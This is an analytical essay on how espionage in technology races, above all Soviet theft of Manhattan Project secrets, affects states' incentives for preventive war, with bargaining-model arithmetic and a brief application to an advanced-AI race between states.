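# Espionage in technology races and its effect on the incentive for preventive war

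## Why would a state start a war over a technology, and where does espionage come in?

A technology race is a competition between states to be first with a weapon or technique that could change the balance of power between them. The race for the atomic bomb is the standard example, and many writers on the rivalry between the United States and China now treat the race for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the next one. The leader is the state ahead, the follower is the state behind, and the lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level.

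A state in such a race may attack before anyone finishes, while its odds are still good, if it expects the technology to shift the balance of power against it. Political scientists call this preventive war. Espionage affects this choice because spies can copy the technology (Soviet agents took atomic bomb designs from the Manhattan Project), find out how far the rival has got, or sabotage the rival's work. It is not obvious whether this makes an attack more or less likely, and the answer can differ between the leader and the follower even when the act of spying is the same.

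### Preventive and preemptive war

In *Preventive War*, Levy describes the reasoning behind preventive war as "better now than later". A state sees a rival rising and expects its own relative power to fall. It fears weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from the rival and perhaps a war on worse terms, so it uses force early. In an older article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy tied the strength of this motive to what leaders expect, including how fast their state will decline, how far behind it will end up and how likely a later war is.

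A state starts a preemptive war when it believes an attack is imminent and wants to strike first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff in town neither can credibly promise not to. Their problem is the advantage of shooting first. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its position to worsen over time, and it may face no threat of attack.

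Politicians blur the words "preemptive" and "preventive", and they have a legal reason to. Israeli leaders called their June 2025 attack on Iran "preemptive". According to DW's *Israel's Iran attack sparks legal debate* (2025), "preventive" was the likelier label, because the law of self-defence requires an imminent attack and most legal analysts saw none. In *Who Decides When America Goes to War?*, Preble (2026) called the American war on Iran the following year "a premeditated, preventive war".

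Most shifts in power come slowly, through growth in population or industry, and leave time to rearm or find allies. A new technology can shift power suddenly. Levy argues that even a limited shift is most likely to provoke force when it carries the rival across a military threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold. He also cites the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would have let Russia move armies to East Asia and was part of why Japan attacked in 1904. However, Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it around 1900.

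### Why the two sides do not strike a bargain

War is harder to explain than it looks because it is destructive. If one state would win a war seven times in ten, both sides would do better to divide whatever they are quarrelling over roughly 70 to 30 and avoid the deaths and ruined cities. A rising state, in particular, should be glad to make concessions to a rival that might attack it while it is weak. Fearon therefore asks what stops rational governments from finding such a deal, and he gives two main answers.

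One cause of war is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and resolve, and each has a motive to bluff, so each discounts what the other says. Before the war of 1904, the Russians thought little of the Japanese military. Japan was willing to compromise and could have gained from correcting them. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have given away its plan. A state with a secret weapons programme faces the same problem, because a convincing account of the programme would reveal its secrets.

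Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to exploit that strength. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans for the next twenty years, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have had an incentive to demand more, whatever its leaders felt in 1914. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

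Better intelligence can prevent a war caused by misjudging the other side's strength, but by itself it can't prevent one caused by a broken-promise problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both governments know the present and future balance of power perfectly, and one still attacks.

### The decision to attack as an inequality

A small model shows when preventive war occurs. It follows Fearon's set-up, except that war causes losses in every period. This is closer to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), where fighting destroys part of everything the two sides could have shared afterwards.

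Two states divide a pie worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now and with a lower probability, p2, if it fought in any later period. A war settles the division permanently. In each period from then on, the declining state gets, on average, a share equal to its probability of winning, minus a cost c. Both states value a payoff one period away at d times the same payoff today, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the states are patient.

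If the declining state fights now, it gets p1 - c in this period and every later one. Discounted by a factor of d each period, these payoffs add up to (p1 - c)(1 + d + d² + ...), which equals (p1 - c)/(1 - d).

If it waits, the most the rising state can hand over today is the whole pie, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state has no reason to offer more than would just keep its rival from fighting, and that is the new war value, p2 - c per period. Seen from today, the stream is worth d(p2 - c)/(1 - d). So the declining state attacks when

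(p1 - c)/(1 - d) > 1 + d(p2 - c)/(1 - d).

If p2 is smaller than c, a later war would be worth less than nothing to the declining state. It would give in without a fight, so the last term is zero.

If d = 0.9, c = 0.1, and the state's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3, fighting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth at most 2.8. The state therefore attacks, even though the rival has offered it everything in dispute today. Even a fall to 0.65 would be enough. Real states are plainly not so quick to fight, so we should ask which assumptions make the state in the model attack so readily.

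The first assumption to question is that the rising state keeps all the savings from peace. The inequality assumes this, so a higher cost of war does little to deter the declining state. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the value of fighting now by 1.5, but it also lowers the value of waiting by 1.35, because the rising state will use its rival's greater reluctance to fight to demand more later. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. A very patient state then attacks only if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the pie that a war would leave, exceeds the fraction that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the pie, the fall has to be more than 25 percentage points. Real bargaining presumably lies between the two versions. The sole owner of a decisive technology could dictate terms, so the version in which the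 rising state keeps all the savings is probably the better guide to extreme cases.

The speed of the decline also matters. In the model, power falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in one period. If the same drop is spread evenly over ten periods and the other numbers are unchanged, the declining state never attacks, because in each period the current concession outweighs the next small loss. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus that peace leaves to divide. He finds the same mechanism in preemptive war, where a state that doesn't strike first gives that advantage to its opponent all at once.

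Another assumption is that war settles matters for good, which fits a conquest much better than an air raid on a laboratory. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too temporary to justify the risk. Suppose that in the example a strike preserves the old balance for only two periods, after which the rival has recovered and the state's chance of winning drops to 0.3. The strike is then worth 2.76, slightly less than waiting. If the balance holds for three periods, the strike is worth 3.08 and the state attacks.

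Finally, the rising state can concede no more than everything now in dispute. It cannot credibly add future concessions, because it will want to break that promise once it is stronger. One way around this, according to Fearon, is for the rising state to hand over some of the sources of its new strength, which removes the reason for attacking it. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this purpose.

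Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may decide that fighting one war would cost less than deterring a rival indefinitely. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The inequality leaves this cost out, so it may understate the incentive to attack in a long arms race.

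### Two motives for attack

In a technology race, either side can be the declining state.

A follower declines if the leader is about to gain a monopoly, so it strikes to prevent that. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war today and almost none once the leader has finished. With d and c as before, fighting now is worth 4 and waiting is worth only 1, the value of today's pie. Even a follower with one chance in four of winning would fight, since fighting would still be worth 1.5. Here, however, the cost of war does affect the decision. The follower's future is worth nothing if it waits, so a higher c cannot lower the value of a later war, and the whole cost counts against attacking now. A follower that expects a war to cost more than it could hope to win will not attack. Levy observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, with Japan in 1941 as the important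 exception. There is no clear example of a follower's strike in the nuclear age, since the United States finished its bomb during a war it was already fighting.

A leader faces decline when the follower is about to catch up, and it strikes to keep its monopoly. If its chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, fighting now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 4.6. The leader has less to fear from waiting than the follower does, because it stands to lose its superiority but not its independence, though it also has the better odds today. Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 fit this pattern, as Israel has nuclear weapons and its neighbours had none.

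Much of the argument about AI concerns how much power the country that falls behind would lose. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people across most mental tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that a country that developed ASI alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that no rival or coalition could resist it. No outside power could then punish that country for breaking its word, so every promise it had made beforehand would be worthless. He stresses that if the country could guarantee to share the resulting wealth, others would much prefer accepting its ASI to risking a nuclear war. One reader replied that he had looked into the question and put the chance of such an advantage below 10 percent.

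Fearon is sceptical that advanced AI would give states much reason for preventive war. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to provide a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power or a near-perfect defence against its weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion. On this view, falling behind in AI would barely reduce a state's chances in a war for survival if it had a secure nuclear arsenal, so it would have little reason to strike preventively. Fearon allows that AI could help a state seize territory its opponent cares about less. His argument is persuasive about invasion and conquest, but it concerns what AI can do, and governments act on what they believe it can do. In the same volume, Karl Mueller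 warns that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible.

### What espionage changes

Copying changes p2. For the follower, it works much like the compensation in Fearon's account, except that the follower takes the source of strength without waiting for the leader to offer it. In the earlier example, the follower's chance would have fallen from one half to almost nothing. If theft keeps that chance at 0.45, waiting becomes worth as much as 4.15 while fighting is still worth 4, so the follower no longer has a reason to attack.

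The same theft lowers the leader's p2. A leader that expected to stay at 0.9 had no reason to strike, but it gains one if it now expects to fall to 0.5. Theft can therefore shift the motive for war from the trailing state to the leader without removing it. The balance between the two effects depends on how much of the lead the theft erases and whether the leader finds out in time to act.

Observing changes what a government believes about p1, p2 and the date of the fall, but does not in itself change the true values of p1 and p2. Outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellite pictures, as Delaney points out, but they cannot see which algorithms run inside them. That is private information in Fearon's sense, and a government needs something like a spy in the leading project to learn it. The spy's reports may calm the government or alarm it. Observing can also raise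 p1 itself, because an attacker that knows which buildings matter is more likely to succeed.

Sabotage also affects p2, but by delaying the rival's programme. If the programme breaks down, the balance next period looks much as it does today, so p2 stays close to p1. When the two are equal, the inequality can never hold, because the state can always accept what the rival offers now and still fight later on the same terms. Levy accordingly counts covert action among the alternatives to preventive war. Once the rival repairs the damage, however, the saboteur faces the same choice as before, and it may have lost the access that made the first attempt possible.

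## How much did spying shorten the American nuclear lead?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American lead was a little over four years. For much of the war, Soviet agents copied papers from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme in which Britain and Canada were partners. Hardly anyone doubts that this helped, but historians disagree about how much. Spying barely shortened the lead if it saved the Soviets a few months, but cut it by about two-fifths if it saved them three years.

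### What the spies took

The first important document came from Britain. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, concluded that a bomb was possible and would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. John Cairncross, a civil servant who spied for the Soviets, passed on the committee's report. It reached Moscow that October, but the Soviets did not act on it. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons for this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was driving towards Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected that the report was disinformation. According to another oral history from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Britain remained Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple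 of years, because Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and theoretical physicist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain. He joined the British bomb project and then went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) dates his main deliveries from December 1943 to the summer of 1948. The deliveries covered uranium separation, bomb design and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets in 1944 at 19, partly because he did not want only one country to have the bomb. He too described the plutonium bomb and methods of separating uranium.

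Other spies had less to give. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied a sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over reactor data and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee. The list may be incomplete. In 2019 two historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, but they were still waiting for the government files that would show exactly what he had worked on, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

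The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Michael Gordin, who wrote *Red Cloud at Dawn*, a history of the American nuclear monopoly, counted about 1,000 "very pertinent" pages in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010). Both figures could be right if most of the pages were marginal. Even 1,000 pages could hold much more than a few basic principles.

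### Why the implosion design mattered

The simplest atomic bomb uses a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. Together they form a critical mass, the amount needed for an explosive chain reaction. The Americans built the Hiroshima bomb this way. But the builder has to enrich the uranium from less than 1 percent uranium-235, its natural level, to well above 80 percent. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so separating it takes enormous plants.

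Plutonium is easier to get. A reactor makes it out of the ordinary uranium that a gun bomb cannot use, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. But plutonium from a reactor emits neutrons spontaneously. In a gun bomb, these would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force.

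Implosion avoids this problem. Conventional explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is too small or too loosely packed to explode. They go off together and squeeze the ball much faster than a gun could bring pieces of it together. Less plutonium is also needed, because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter.

This design was close to ideal for the Soviets to steal. The Western allies controlled most of the good uranium ore then known. The ore left to the Soviets was adequate for breeding plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun bomb if the material had been available earlier. American control of ore was supposed to hold the Soviets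 back even if they learned the physics, and the theft of the design undid part of that protection.

Fuchs and Hall each reported that a plutonium gun would fail and that implosion was needed instead. Soviet physicists could not yet have discovered this themselves, since they had no plutonium to measure. Accounts differ on how much more the Soviets received. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the two men conveyed only the basic idea, without scales or formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. Holloway believes that Fuchs gave "a rather detailed description", and Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a magazine account of his book, mentions a sketch with components and important dimensions. Holloway's version fits better with the Soviet decision to copy the American plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov,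 the scientific head of the programme, made that choice because they were under pressure to be quick.

Having two sources helped, because Beria feared that the enemy was feeding him false leads to make the Soviet Union waste money, and a design that arrived separately from two men was harder to dismiss. The physicists were cautious too, because they believed they could lose their lives if a test failed.

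### What the Americans published

The American government also made a good deal of information public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and they wanted to make clear what tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss.

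The Smyth Report set out the methods of separating uranium, the problems to expect and the scale of the effort. It did not describe implosion, but readers could learn something from the gaps. According to Gordin, the Soviets got most of what they needed to plan an industry from published sources, such as how many plants to build and the order of the processes. They translated the report and distributed it widely, but only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the stolen papers, and they had to sign for them. An engineer at a Soviet reactor was therefore much more likely to have learned from Smyth than from Fuchs.

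General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let Smyth include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. That was surprisingly generous, given that the American lead was four years. The historian Barton Bernstein, who reviewed Gordin's book in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, thinks it is still unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb. But any estimate of the time that spies saved has to exclude what the Soviets could have learned from the published report, and popular accounts of atomic spying rarely do this.

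### One year, three years or none

According to the Carnegie Corporation account of Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Some writers convert this into a saving of one to two years and others into two to three. The dates allow either, since January 1951 is sixteen months after the Soviet test and December 1952 is forty months after it. In 2018 Holloway gave no number and said only that the Soviets could have proceeded "more slowly" without the intelligence. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, puts the saving at "a year or two".

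Gordin doubts that spying saved the Soviets so much time. The stolen papers were hard to use. They came in random batches, in English and often out of date, and none showed the scale of the factories they described. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check every item repeatedly, and kept a separate team of German scientists as a backup. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research in meetings as if they were his own ideas, and his colleagues redid the work from the beginning. Many learned of the spying only in the late 1980s.

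In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin leaves open whether spying saved the Soviets any time, though he grants that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. In his talk he went a little further and said that they would probably have built a bomb without spies "in not much longer". He is vaguer than Holloway, who gives dates, because he avoids counterfactual reasoning, as he wrote in reply to his reviewers, and any estimate of time saved is counterfactual.

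Soviet physicists did have to check the stolen material, but this does not show that the gain was small. They would have had to run most of those experiments anyway, whether the idea came from Fuchs or from a colleague, and confirming an answer is usually quicker than finding one. Kurchatov, who had read more of the stolen material than almost anyone, wrote during the war that it let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

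Reducing uncertainty can itself save time on average. Suppose, for illustration, that without spies the Soviets had a three-in-four chance of finding implosion without delay and a one-in-four chance of losing four years on a plutonium gun. The most likely saving from espionage would then be nothing, but the average saving would be a year. An American planner estimating how long the monopoly would last should have cared about both numbers. Spying removed the possibility of such a delay, and with it the possibility of a much longer monopoly.

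### Did uranium set the date?

To build a bomb from the design, the Soviets needed plutonium, and in August 1945 they did not know where they would find enough uranium to make it. Groves had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. During the war, Kurchatov had asked the Americans for sixteen tons of uranium compounds through the Lend-Lease aid programme. Groves worried that a refusal would reveal his project, so he sent about half a ton, which helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

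The Soviets started their reactors mostly with captured or newly mined uranium. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. That one find may have saved about as much time as the lower estimates attribute to all the spies together. In 1946 the Soviets located large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in 1951, and about half of them were searching for or mining uranium.

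In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin says that the shortage of uranium, the run-down state of heavy industry and the demands of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most. The order of events supports him. The Soviets had the essentials of the implosion design by the end of 1945, but their chemists did not separate the first plutonium metal until mid-1949. Their experimental reactor started in late 1946. Their first production reactor started in mid-1948 and gave so much trouble that they had to shut it down for a long period. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the test did not take place until August 1949.

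If the Soviets could not have had enough plutonium for a bomb before the summer of 1949, stealing the design saved time only if their physicists would otherwise have finished their own after that. The American program allows a rough estimate. Los Alamos tested its first implosion bomb a little over a year after discovering in 1944 that reactor plutonium would ruin a gun bomb. The Soviets could have made the same discovery in 1947 at the earliest, using traces of plutonium from their experimental reactor, or as late as 1949, using plutonium from the production reactor. At the American pace, they would have had a design between 1948 and the middle of 1950. The stolen design on its own would then have saved between nothing and a year, or more if they had worked more slowly than Los Alamos, which is likely.

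The theft also affected the demand for uranium, however, because the Soviets had enough for the plutonium route. A gun bomb would have had to wait for highly enriched uranium, which their plants first produced in 1951, although they would presumably have put more effort into those plants if they had depended on them. A first bomb in 1951 or 1952 is therefore believable for a programme that had no spies and also failed to think of implosion in time. A programme that thought of it could have built a bomb sooner, so a saving of one to two years seems more likely than three. On that estimate, espionage removed between a fifth and a third of the lead the United States would otherwise have had.

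### What the Soviets could do by themselves

The second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, yielded 38 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the first. Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, describes a Soviet bomb from the same year that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb, was twice as powerful and had a core of both plutonium and uranium-235. It may not have been the device tested in September. Either way, Soviet designers had greatly improved on the American design of 1945 within about two years of copying it.

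The 1951 tests are good evidence that the Soviets would eventually have built a bomb without Fuchs, but only weak evidence of when. By then they had already built and fired an implosion bomb copied from the American design, and it is much easier to improve a machine that works than to invent it.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program allows a clearer comparison because it was almost an accidental experiment. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets two-year-old American ideas for a "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The Soviets set up two groups to look into it. Yakov Zeldovich's group had Fuchs's material, but Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, thought of the layered design that the Soviets tested in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons.

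Meanwhile the Americans had found that their early Super design would not work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, argued in 1952 that anyone who relied on what Fuchs knew must have run into the same failure. Edward Teller, the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, replied that the Soviets might well have advanced much further. Bethe had the better case about the stolen design itself, because copying unfinished work also means copying its mistakes. The implosion papers, by contrast, were so useful partly because the Americans had already shown that the bomb worked.

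### What theft could not supply

Hiroshima was stronger evidence that an atomic bomb was possible than anything spies had supplied, because a secret report that a rival believes something can be done is much easier to doubt than a destroyed city. Moscow had held the MAUD report since 1941, yet in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority. His order also called for more espionage against the American programme, according to the Wilson Center.

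Theft worked best for ideas that fit on a few pages, such as implosion and the warning against the plutonium gun. It helped much less with running a plant. Fuchs and Hall had both sent information on separating uranium, and McNutt had supplied designs from Oak Ridge, but six years after the end of the war the Soviets were only beginning to produce highly enriched uranium. The shortage of ore and the priority given to plutonium explain some of the delay. Much of the rest was probably due to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that documents do not convey. Spies could not copy some of what operators at Oak Ridge knew about keeping the equipment running, because nobody had written it down.

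The Soviets acquired some know-how of this kind by bringing in people who had it. They took about 200 specialists from Germany, including Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project. He became a key figure in making it for Soviet reactors, and after the 1949 test he received the highest Soviet civilian honour, the only German to receive it. The Soviets could not bring Fuchs over while he was spying, because he was useful to them only as long as he stayed where he was.

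The Soviets also had physicists who could judge the value of the stolen papers. In 1941, before any of those papers reached Moscow, Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure the MAUD committee reached that year. When Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942, he saw at once that very good physicists had written it. A country without such physicists would have gained much less from the same 10,000 pages.

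## Why did the United States not strike while it alone had the bomb?

From July 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected the Soviet Union, which it had come to see as an enemy, to build them too. This gave it a motive for preventive war. Several well-known people wanted the American government to attack the Soviet Union, or to threaten an attack unless Stalin gave up his atomic programme. The government did neither. For most of those years it also greatly overestimated how long its monopoly would last, partly because it did not know what Soviet spies had taken.

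### Who wanted to use the monopoly

In January 1946 General Groves wrote that truly realistic Americans would not let any country that was not firmly allied with the United States make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. He proposed no plan for doing this, and he expected the Soviets to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the fullest public case. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of modern weapons, and thought the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation of states and press the Soviets to join. If they still refused after time to consider, he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". After 1946 his main condition was that the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan, an American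 proposal, which they rejected, to put nuclear industry everywhere under international control. In October 1947 the news agency NZPA reported a lecture in Amsterdam in which Russell warned that the next war would be the end of western Europe "except as a site for a few military outposts".

Philosophers still disagree about whether this was advocacy of preventive war. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that it was not, because Russell meant the threat to make war unnecessary and the Soviets could have avoided an attack by complying. Perkins (1994) calls it conditional advocacy. Lackey argues in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that Russell did call for preventive war. Russell eventually accepted the charge himself, telling a BBC interviewer in 1959, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996).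 Such a threat works only if the other government believes it, so anyone who recommends it should be willing to go to war, as Russell seems to have been. But unlike a plain call for attack, his demand let the Soviets make the kind of concession that, in Fearon's account, removes the reason for a preventive war.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the implosion design, apparently favored a strike on the Soviet Union without conditions. He is often quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark probably dates from about 1950, but Blitz traces it to a 1957 *Life* article published after von Neumann's death, so the wording is second-hand.

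General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, had a theory to justify preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a report on the air war against Japan, written mostly by Anderson, which argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is defence. Anderson lectured along these lines for years. At the start of September 1950, he recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his post. A week earlier, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews had said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the country should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Both the interview and the speech came a year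 after the Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly.

The idea of striking first came closest to official policy in December 1947. A board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the United States to revise its notion of aggression, because "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs for President Truman and said the decision was political and his to make. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that the passages concerned a law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Truman did not take up the proposal. Gentile counts it as planning for preventive war, but much of it concerns striking an enemy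 already preparing a surprise attack, which is closer to preemption. Groves and Anderson had in mind a rival that might be years from being able to attack.

Historians also differ on how many people in Washington thought this way. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, remembered "a very small but earnest minority". In *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article on the shifting nuclear balance, Marc Trachtenberg found such thinking much more common in the government and the armed forces. But his study begins in 1949, so it is better evidence of how officials reacted to losing the monopoly than of how they behaved while they had it.

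### When did Washington expect a Soviet bomb?

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviets to have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953, which was only slightly too late. Over the next three years their estimates became less accurate, despite further study. In December 1947 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost out of the question. In July 1948 its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The agency gave the same dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, its analysts were still repeating mid-1953 three weeks after the test,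 just before Truman announced it to the public.

The analysts' main error was about uranium. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that Soviet security left them with few facts, so they combined pre-war geological surveys with the American timetable. The surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

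American analysts had a good clue. In early 1947 a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in the nuclear industry, where it helped turn ore into uranium metal, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked out that this would supply two large plutonium reactors. They then concluded that the Soviets could not be running such a programme because ore surveys showed they lacked the uranium, when a better inference would have been that the surveys were wrong.

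Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes the historian Vince Houghton's organisational explanation. Groves had run wartime intelligence on the German bomb from a single office, but nobody had the same control over intelligence on the Soviet one. This may explain why the calcium reports had so little influence. Steury found that none of the about 80 estimates the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

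The late date predicted for the Soviet bomb weakened the argument for an early attack, even for people who accepted preventive war in principle. A state whose lead will last several years does best to wait until shortly before it ends, especially while its arsenal is growing. A president who trusted the July 1948 memo would have thought he had at least two years to decide, and probably five, when he had less than fourteen months.

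The memo also made the coming decline look mild. Hillenkoetter expected the Soviets to have at most 50 bombs in 1955 if they finished their first in 1950, and at most 20 if they finished it in 1953. In April 1950 the National Security Council, which advises the president, was using a forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954.

### What could the bombs have done?

The American arsenal was tiny at first. Declassified government figures show two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Crews needed about two days to assemble each one. The total then rose quickly, to about 170 in 1949 and 300 in 1950. The war plan for 1949 called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days, so a year before the Soviet test the Air Force had fewer bombs than targets.

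In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs on the planned attack on the Soviet Union. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that, if every bomb reached its target, the attack would cause as many as 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties. The Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. According to the report, it would not surrender, and the bombing would confirm for most of its people what their government had said about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. The attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages, above all of fuel, would slow it down later.

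The committee judged the advantages of using the bomb early in a war to be "transcending", and the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviets would recover more slowly than the figures indicated. More importantly, the committee had to work out how to defeat the Soviet Union after a Soviet attack. Keeping the monopoly would have taken fewer bombs, because the Air Force would only have had to destroy the reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium and perhaps the mines. But it would have needed to know where they were. The CIA had learned from German scientists about a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and laboratories on the Black Sea. These were worth bombing, but the Soviets made plutonium elsewhere.

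Even a precise raid would have left the Soviet army free to march west in response. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and its European allies were weak. Some of the worst damage from an American preventive war would therefore have fallen on France, West Germany and the Low Countries, whose governments would have had no say in starting it. In the model of preventive war, this is a high cost of fighting for the whole alliance, even if Soviet forces could not reach the United States.

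The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, finds these military explanations incomplete. The United States had few bombs because Truman did not put more resources into making them, and it built many more after the Berlin crisis of 1948. Its armies were small because it had chosen to disband them. If it did so because it relied on the bomb to offset Soviet tanks, it had even more reason to protect its monopoly. Japan's surrender days after Nagasaki also casts doubt on the claim that bombing could not force a surrender.

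The first two replies are good, but they concern what the United States could have prepared for in 1945. By the time relations with Moscow broke down, Truman had only the arsenal and army that earlier decisions had left him. The comparison with Japan is weaker, because by August 1945 Japan had lost its navy and most of its empire and the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it, whereas Stalin had the largest army in Europe.

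### Would Americans have accepted it?

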